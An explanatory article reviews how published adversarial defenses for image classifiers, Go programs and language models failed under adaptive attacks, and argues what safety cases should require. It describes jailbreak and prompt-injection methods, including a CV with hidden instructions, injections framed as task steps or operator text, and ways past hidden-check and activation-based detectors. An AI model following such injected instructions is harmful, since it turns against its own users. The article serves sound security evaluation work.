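# The burden of proof for AI safety claims after repeated failures of adversarial defenses

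## Background: attacks, defenses and safety cases

An adversarial defense is a technique meant to help a machine learning model resist inputs designed to make it fail. Researchers proposed such defenses first for programs that label images and later for language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Most of the defenses looked strong in their authors' tests, but most of those that other researchers later attacked gave little protection. Test results of the same kind now support claims about AI products, such as that a chatbot will not help someone build a weapon or that an email assistant will not leak its owner's mail. The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for such a claim, and if whoever bears that duty fails to meet it, the claim should not be accepted.

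### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The usual illustration is an image. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, receives a picture as a long list of numbers that record the brightness and color of each pixel. The attacker nudges these numbers up or down. To keep the change small, researchers set a limit, written ε (epsilon). If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, a common rule is

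‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of size. This norm is the largest change to any pixel value, so the rule means that no pixel value may change by more than ε.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an attack on an image classifier called GoogLeNet. The attack changed each input value of a photograph by a small amount, ε, set at .007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person could not see the change, but GoogLeNet gave the photograph a different label. The researchers explained that tiny changes add up. A very simple classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If the image has n values and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction that favors the wrong answer shifts the sum by εmn.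 With ε at .007 and 150,000 values, the shift is 1,050 times the average weight, although no single value has moved visibly. The researchers also attacked a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and it got 99% of the altered images wrong. That attack used a much larger ε of .25, but people could still read the digits.

An attack on a classifier harms whoever relies on its labels. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a computer owner whose malware detector labels a malicious file as safe. They are less worried about the often-repeated example of an altered road sign that misleads a self-driving car, since few attackers stand to make money from it.

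A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot tutor that must not write finished essays. A pupil asks for an essay, and the tutor refuses. The pupil then asks for a scene in a play in which a character reads the essay aloud, and the tutor writes the scene with the essay in it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists this kind of role-play as a standard technique in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The user is the attacker, and the harm falls on others, such as the teacher in this example or the public in the cases that worry developers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually aim at content that is harmful to people at large.

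With a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The term means instructions hidden in content a model reads, which turn it against its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. One candidate has put a line of invisible text in his CV that instructs the model to approve him for interview. The model follows it. The recruiter gets a worthless score and the better candidates lose a fair hearing. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and also uses the broader term for instructions that users type themselves. Here the term covers only the indirect kind.)

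The weakness comes from how language models work. A database can keep commands separate from stored data, but a language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV. This is why David C thinks developers may never fully fix the problem. The danger also grows as models become able to do more. An agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a mail account, may read [dozens of outside documents in one task](), and an attacker could have written any of them.

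The figure comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). These attacks commonly arrive by email. In a case from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), an outsider plants an instruction in a message, and an agent reads it while summarizing the user's inbox. Showing users the hidden text would give only limited protection, since they might not understand it or might fail to reject it.

### Kinds of defense

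Most defenses against these attacks belong to one of five kinds.

- Training on attacks adds hostile inputs to the model's training data, together with the response that the model should have given.
- Detectors and filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into a model or comes out of it, and block whatever they flag.
- Prompting defenses add wording or markers to the text that the model receives, for instance to show which passages come from outside.
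- Hidden checks rely on something that the attacker is not supposed to know, such as a secret word that a model must repeat after reading a suspicious document; if the word fails to appear, the document has probably redirected the model.
- System design limits what the whole system can do, whatever the model's output.

Training on attacks is the oldest of these defenses. In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors used it to cut one model's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, when tested with the same attack method they had used in training. Newer detectors look for signs of an injected instruction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) covers several of them. System design differs from the other defenses because it does not depend on the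 model resisting an attack. For example, removing an agent's ability to send email prevents attackers from using it to send messages, but also prevents legitimate use.

A safeguard is a defense, or a set of defenses, protecting a system in use. Developers now tend to layer several defenses. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, they combine measures in training, at release and in monitoring afterwards so that one failure does less damage. Layering helps most when the layers fail on different inputs. NIST warns that a detector built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

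### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The same review reports that success rates for prompt injection fell over time in 2025. Interpreting such a rate requires knowing the threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. In the CV example, the attacker might want an interview, know roughly how the screening software works, be able to submit one document a week and have no money to spend. Carlini and his co-authors advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. They allow defenders to rely on a small secret that can be replaced after a leak, such as a password, but not on a secret method.

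Suppose the company that sells the screening software uses a very crude defense. It collects 200 phrases that attackers have used to override a model's instructions, and its filter rejects any CV that contains one of them. The company tests the filter on 500 CVs from a public collection of old attacks, each of which happens to contain a phrase on the list. The filter rejects all 500, so the attack success rate, here the share of attempts that succeed, is 0%. This is a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand.

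A candidate who has heard about the filter writes the same instruction in different words. Nothing on the list matches, so the text reaches the model. If the model ignores it, the candidate rewords it and applies again the next week. This is an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the particular defense under test. David C names filters of this type as a technique to be wary of, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The filter is no worse than when the company tested it, but the 0% result mostly reflected the 500 old CVs used in that test.

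Cleverer defenses can fail in the same way. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defenses for language models, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Part of the reason is that attackers developed the well-known attacks against earlier defenses. Carlini and colleagues argue that those attacks may work badly on a new defense simply because nobody has adapted them to it.

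Running more ordinary tests also doesn't make up for failing to test against an attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would almost certainly pass them all. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and may find the one that fails much sooner.

Static tests are useful because they take little effort to run, anyone can repeat them, and a defense that fails against old attacks needs no further study. A filter that stops only lazy attackers may also be worth running, as Nasr and colleagues grant in the case of detectors. It is a mistake, though, to offer static results as evidence about attackers who adapt.

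### Safety cases

A company cannot decide whether to release a product from a test result alone. Other dangerous industries often link test results to that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases date from 1965, when the UK nuclear industry began using them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aviation and car manufacturing use them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues for extending them to the most capable AI systems, and stresses that a system is assumed unsafe unless the argument convinces the reader otherwise. The argument has to address the outcome, so a list of good practices that the developer followed is not enough.

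A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "this assistant gives beginners no useful help with making a weapon". Evidence is a record of what somebody found, for example that a red team (people assigned to break the system to test it) spent 300 hours and got useful answers to 2 of 50 forbidden requests. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would have to show that the red team was at least as skilled as the people the developer is worried about, that the 50 requests resemble what such people would ask, and that two useful answers are few enough. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published AI safety case for presenting evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two.

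The sentence "the safeguard stops misuse" would come somewhere in the middle of such a structure. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, outline a case for an imaginary AI assistant which, without safeguards, would give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. Simplified, part of it looks like this:

- The assistant does not raise the risk of a certain kind of harm above a threshold T.
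  - It could raise that risk only by helping novices along one particular route.
  - With the safeguards in place, its help along that route leaves the risk below T. *("The safeguard stops misuse" belongs here.)*
    - The tests of the safeguards overstate the risk if they err at all.
    - If the risk starts to climb towards T, the developer will correct it in time.
  - The safeguards will stay in place and keep working while the assistant is in use.

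The outline's version of the everyday sentence is narrower. It covers one sort of user and one route to harm, and it sets a limit on risk instead of ruling out misuse. If an attacker shows that the safeguards do not keep the risk below T, the claim at the top loses its support, even if the rest of the argument is sound.

AI developers are still some way from routinely arguing like this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some engineers think they give false assurance. Feakins and colleagues defend the format but argue that AI researchers who use it rely too heavily on tests at the moment of release. They point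 out that people trust an aircraft engine because of careful decisions throughout its design as well as successful test flights.

For many AI safeguards, most of the evidence is that someone tried to break them and failed, and often that person also built them. Builders know their defense better than anyone, but they have also spent months wanting it to work, and Carlini and colleagues warn that people in that position easily mistake a few failed attacks for proof. Even without that bias, the defender has the harder task, because an attacker needs to find only one way through while a defender has to show that there is none, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. It is therefore unclear how much confidence a defense deserves for surviving its builders' own tests.

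## The record of defenses for image classifiers and game-playing systems

Independent researchers have re-tested published defenses for image classifiers since at least 2016, so their results can be compared with those the builders reported. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within an agreed limit. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attacker. Most of the experiments below use either MNIST, a public collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a public collection of small color photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes.

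### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a classifier twice. A first network learns from ordinary labels, such as "this is a 7". The researchers record the probabilities it gives to every digit, perhaps 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1, and train a second network on those probabilities. They expected this to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in an image. They tested the defense with an attack that some of them had published earlier. The attack's success rate per attempt fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

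*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and his co-authors had used against GoogLeNet. Both this attack and the one in the original test were older than the defense. That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented a slightly modified version of the attack from the original test. Against a distilled network, it succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86%. The comparison is a little unfair because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped. Their next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three stronger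 attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

### How gradient masking misleads a test

The original attack really did fail on distilled networks. The reason lies in how such attacks search.

A classifier computes a raw score z for each category and then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate a gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error would change if each pixel value increased slightly. Most attacks on image classifiers change the pixel values in the direction that raises the error, recalculate the gradient, and repeat.

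Papernot and colleagues divided the network's scores by a constant, T, before applying softmax during training, but not afterward. The network therefore learned to produce scores about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that with T at 100, the combined size of a network's scores averaged 482, compared with 5.8 without distillation.

Suppose an ordinary network is given an image of a 7 and assigns a score of 4 to "7" and 0 to "1". Ignoring the other digits, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 98% and 2%. If the attacker brightens a pixel, the 2% changes slightly, and the gradient measures how much. If both scores are multiplied by 100, the probability of "1" drops to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which a computer using 32-bit precision stores as zero. Brightening a pixel still changes the scores, but the stored probability stays at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, so the attack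 has no direction to move in and the tester records that it failed.

But the label depends only on which score is largest, and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change that. Any altered image that fooled the network before the multiplication still fools it afterwards, although the attack can no longer find that image.

Distillation produced gradient masking, in which the model's mistakes remain but the information that attacks normally use to find them disappears. Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and they attributed their defense's success to this. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that the smaller gradients instead kept the test from finding the model's remaining mistakes.

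### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered images rather than label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know that a detector was present. An attacker who knew everything about the detector could get past any of the ten. Five of the detectors made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

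One of the detectors added an eleventh category, "adversarial", to a classifier of ten digits. It caught 98.5% of the altered images that Carlini and Wagner had made for the undefended classifier. When they ran the same attack directly on the defended classifier, it succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They left out two others that came with mathematical proofs, which are a different sort of evidence. The designers of all nine claimed protection against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly.

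Some defenses masked the gradient by using an operation, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so a gradient calculated on one run was a poor guide to the next. Still others passed the image through such a long series of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew too large to use.

One of the randomized defenses resized each image by a random amount and placed it at random within a larger frame. Under its designers' strongest attack, the model still correctly labeled 32.8% of the images it had labeled correctly before. The designers dismissed an attack covering many more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over the random choices, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

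Another defense, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with training on attacks, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 30% in the re-test. In the original results, altered images made on a separate model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended model had reduced it only to 80%. Extra access cannot make an attacker's best option worse, so the full-access attack must have been working badly. Researchers later included warning signs like this one in checklists for testing defenses.

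### When the builders did try adaptive attacks

Builders responded to these results by testing more of their defenses with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, almost all with adaptive tests, and still got past every one using existing techniques. Many builders had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without working out what attack their own defense required.

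One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient at any single point is almost useless, as the designers intended. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version that was also trained on attacks. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

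The evaluation of another defense, *The Odds are Odd*, had a subtler flaw. This detector adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the model's scores shift in an unusual way. Its designers reported a 71.4% detection rate, and they had tried an attack that allowed for the noise. But that attack still pushed the model towards extreme confidence in a wrong answer, which helped to trigger the detector. Tramèr and colleagues looked for altered images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary photograph. The detector caught none of them, although it rejected some unaltered images.

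Thirteen out of thirteen is an alarming result, but it isn't an estimate of how often defenses fail. Tramèr and colleagues picked papers to illustrate different ideas, and they kept only one where two seemed likely to fail in the same way. (They did report on every defense they picked, so they were not hiding survivors.)

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) covers a broader sample. It applies AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to over 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models that did not use randomness, all but one had lower robust accuracy than their builders had published. The drop was larger than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and larger than 30 for 8 of those. In the worst case, accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. The other 36 models lost ten points or less, so the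 typical published figure in this sample was too high but still informative.

AutoAttack combines different methods because any one of them may fail badly on a particular model. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, one of its gradient attacks left accuracy at 79.67%. A tester using only that attack would have thought the model nearly invulnerable. The four together brought it down to 40.22%. (The model's own builders had not been fooled, and had reported 43.17%.)

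AutoAttack is not tailored to the defense under test, so a stronger attack may still lower the robust accuracy it measures. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. For one k-Winners-Take-All model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.50%, and running two of its four attacks with more restarts reduced that to 7.40%.

Defenses have kept failing despite better tools and well-known warnings. AI-Guardian was published in 2023 at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, found that it made a classifier no more robust than an undefended one. GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code, following his instructions.

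The same conference accepted a defense called Sabre for 2024. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced its apparent success to a bug in the evaluation code that masked the gradients, which peer reviewers had not caught. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's designers then released three revised versions, one after another, and Carlini broke each by changing a single line or setting.

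Simple programs running on modest budgets broke most of these defenses. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is unusual in computer security, where the best attacks normally depend on human ingenuity. These programs also made image defenses easy to re-test, which is partly why their record is so well documented.

### Adversarial training

The main survivor is training on attacks, which researchers call adversarial training. Goodfellow and his co-authors had used a one-step attack for this. A later version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, one of the nine defenses from ICLR 2018, uses a stronger attack that takes many steps. It tries to solve this problem:

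θ* = arg min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ ∈ [−ε, ε]^N) ℓ(x + δ; y; F_θ) ]

In the formula, F_θ is the classifier with adjustable weights θ, x is an image with N pixel values, and y is its correct label. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the classifier is. The attacker chooses a change δ, within the limit ε, to make the loss as large as possible. Training then chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average (E) over the training images. In practice nobody can find the exact worst case, so the trainer runs a gradient attack on each image and uses the result in its place.

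The formula also helps explain why adding a second defense to adversarial training can make it worse. If the added defense masks gradients, the attack used in training finds only weak adversarial examples, and the model never learns to resist strong ones. On CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for adversarial training alone and 30% when thermometer encoding was added.

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Madry and colleagues had claimed for their defense. AutoAttack later lowered it from 47.04% to 44.04%, for a model with 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images. The other ICLR 2018 defense that held up, a related method, had a claimed robust accuracy of only 16% under a smaller limit on changes to the image, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 15%. They attributed the modest claim to its designers having used a strong attack from the start.

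RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, has tracked progress since then. In its standard CIFAR-10 test, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The gap between clean and robust accuracy has narrowed from 43 percentage points to 20, but this took a much larger network and 300 million extra synthetic images, for a task with ten categories and tiny pictures. An attacker can still spoil about one in five of the images the best model would otherwise get right. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024, so it may be missing newer results.

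These percentages also apply to only one threat model. Athalye and colleagues warn that training against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection against attacks constrained in other ways. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the same weakness and adds that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and still somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

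### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers may be unusually hard to defend because they make plenty of ordinary mistakes and an attacker can alter thousands of pixel values at once. Programs that play the board game Go seem much easier to defend. The best ones play far better than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the programs train by playing against opponents who are trying to win.

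Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. It learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, that is, without looking ahead.

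The researchers patched this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it exploited an unrelated weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. This adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a measure of how much the program searches before each move. At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, where a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program.

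The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. KataGo usually rated its own chance of winning above 99% until just before it lost the ring of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

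In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of its training games. The old adversary's win rate fell steadily, to 0 out of 50 games in one test. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put three defenses through the same treatment.

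- **More training on ring positions.** KataGo's developers had continued this for over a year. A new adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, with a trick that had nothing to do with rings.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** The researchers trained an adversary, trained KataGo to resist it, and continued for nine rounds. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. A fresh one, trained with under 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits.
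- **A different kind of network.** They built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network that KataGo uses. An adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, again with a ring.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The fresh adversary in the nine-round experiment won only 4% of games once the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move, and doing better at high search settings took an adversary with about a quarter of the defended program's training compute. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and nearly all of this evidence concerns KataGo and closely related programs. Still, the results count against the hope that a system will become robust just by becoming very capable. They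 also show that success against one attack can be weak evidence of robustness to similar attacks. The different rings look much alike to a human player and are equally easy to handle, but a program trained to survive one kind kept losing to the next.

### The studies compared

For Go, "broken" in this table means that a newly trained adversary won a large share of games against the defended program.

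| Study | Defenses tested | Number broken | Why the original test missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | Defensive distillation | 1 of 1 | The attacks relied on gradients that the defense had masked |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors | All 10 evaded; 5 gave no added robustness | The attacks were weak or not aimed at the detector |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 from ICLR 2018 | 6 fully, 1 partly | Masked gradients |
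| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 from leading conferences | 13 | The adaptive attacks were borrowed, badly run or aimed at the wrong goal |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | 49 models without randomness | 13 lost more than 10 points | Too few kinds of attack, poorly tuned |
| Carlini, 2023 | AI-Guardian | 1 of 1 | Reviewers accepted an evaluation that contained warning signs |
| Carlini, 2024 | Sabre and three revisions | All 4 versions | A bug in the evaluation code masked the gradients |
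| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 2 for KataGo | 2 | The defense had only faced the adversary it was built to stop |
| Tseng and colleagues, 2024 | 3 for Go programs | 3 | Success against known adversaries did not carry over to new ones |

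## The record of defenses for language models

Researchers who build defenses for language models could have learned from ten years of failures with image classifiers, but many still test against a fixed set of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than the practice of a decade ago. Language models are also harder to attack automatically. A program can change a pixel value slightly, but it has to replace a whole word with another, which may change the model's answer unpredictably. The gradient attacks that broke image defenses with little computation are therefore slow and unreliable on text.

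In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported a 100% attack success rate against GPT-4o, several Llama models and every Claude model of the time. Those models are now obsolete, but the researchers' explanation remains more relevant. They explained that different models had different weak points, so an attack had to suit its target.

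### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released their study in October 2025 and published it in 2026 at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They chose twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques: prompting, training on attacks, detectors and hidden checks. They used four methods to attack these defenses.

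- Gradient attacks change a text piece by piece in whatever direction makes the forbidden answer more likely. They require access to the model's internals, and the team used one against a single defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks. That model receives a description of the defense, makes five attempts at a target and gets a score for each. Training then makes it more likely to repeat what scored well.
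- Automated search keeps a pool of promising texts and has a language model rewrite them, with up to 800 queries to the system under attack.
- A public contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 people, who between them beat every challenge and did better than the automated search.

With each method, the attacker could see the result of each attempt and revise the attack. The team also allowed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could fail at all, not how much computation it would take to defeat it.

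They tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. In each of 80 scenarios, an agent working on a user's request encounters a document in which the attacker has planted an instruction. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out that instruction, for seven defenses on two underlying models. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows how many user tasks the Gemini agent completed when not under attack.

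| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | User tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
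| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate on GPT-5 Mini even with no defense, so any new defense tested on that model would have appeared perfect, whether or not it worked. Spotlighting's lowest attack success rate, 1%, also partly reflects the model used. Spotlighting was paired with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, on which the attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. Adaptive search succeeded against the pair in 99% of scenarios.

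The other five defenses are either models in their own right or needed a different test.

| Defense | What it does | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | Trains a model to resist injected instructions | 96% of AgentDojo scenarios (2% in the builders' fixed test) |
| StruQ | Trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it is given | The model produced the attacker's phrase in every case |
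| Circuit Breakers | Trains a model so that harmful answers derail before they come out | 100% success on requests for harmful content |
| RPO | Adds protective wording that a program has optimized | 98% success on requests for harmful content |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading a document | The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense |

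### Why they failed

Spotlighting marks the text that a model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. Successful attacks often presented the malicious action as a necessary step in that task, so emphasizing the task did not stop them.

The trained defenses had learned from attacks that their builders prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with adversarial training for image classifiers, which generates new attacks throughout training. They got past the trained defenses mostly with text that imitated instructions from the system's operator.

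Detectors had a different problem. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block real notes. Some of these detectors were already blocking too much. With PIGuard or Protect AI, the Gemini agent completed 39% of its users' tasks, compared with 74% with no defense. PIGuard was the hardest of the four to get past, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep that advantage if tuned to let more legitimate text through.

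Attackers got around the hidden checks without learning the secret. The attack on Data Sentinel left the secret word alone and redefined the user's task, so the model passed the check and then did the wrong task. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the document. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about it, by finding texts that happened to work only in the first run. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design, so keeping the design secret would have stopped about one attack in five.

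Some defenses slowed the search. Against Gemini, the typical successful search took 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Tripling the number of queries is useful if each one risks detection, but 46 is still very few. The choice of model mattered at least as much. With no defense, a quarter of the searches against GPT-5 Mini failed, while all of those against Gemini succeeded. Nasr and colleagues expect that more of the searches against GPT-5 Mini would succeed with a larger budget.

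These twelve defenses, like the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested, are not a random sample. The team attacked each one with the method they thought most likely to succeed. They left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of these scenarios.

The study's percentages are not a ranking of the defenses either, because the tests differ. Rates from a single test can also be misleading. In the human contest, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when PromptGuard was protecting it, compared with 9.3% when it had no defense. PromptGuard probably did not help the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest working attack, which encouraged people who had found one to keep submitting shorter versions of it.

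### Other re-tests

An earlier paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), reported results similar to those of Nasr and colleagues. It tested eight defenses for agents and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

Circuit Breakers has failed at least twice, under different threat models. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler reached a 100% success rate on both of the models its builders had released, with only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation, as Derya and Sunar (2026) recount in *Revisiting JBShield*. That attack alters the numbers that represent words inside the model, which someone can do after downloading the model but not by typing into a chatbot. The later attack by Nasr and colleagues broke the defense with normal text, which ordinary users can type.

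Derya and Sunar study JBShield, a defense that checks a model's internal activations for two signals. One indicates that a request is harmful, and the other that it resembles a known type of jailbreak. JBShield flags a request only if both signals are strong. Its builders had tested it against an attack meant to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second, and reported that the attack had a 0% success rate on the model Llama-3-8B.

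JBShield flags an input only when it detects both signals, so an attacker who suppresses either one gets through, however strong the other is. Derya and Sunar designed an attack that suppressed the harm signal while also making the model less inclined to refuse. It produced a candidate input for 88 of 100 harmful requests. JBShield detected the harm signal in none of these candidates, and the model gave a harmful answer to 53.4% of them. JBShield has a second component that steers the model back towards safe behavior, and with this switched on the rate was 30.7%. Recalibrating the defense with more or fewer examples did not fix the weakness, and in one case the rate rose to 64.1%.

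They then built a replacement that takes 15 measurements, at three depths in the network and five positions in the text, and flags any request whose pattern matches neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones. It caught all 164 of the inputs they had made to beat JBShield at a setting meant to flag 5% of ordinary requests by mistake, and 81% of them at a setting meant to flag 1%.

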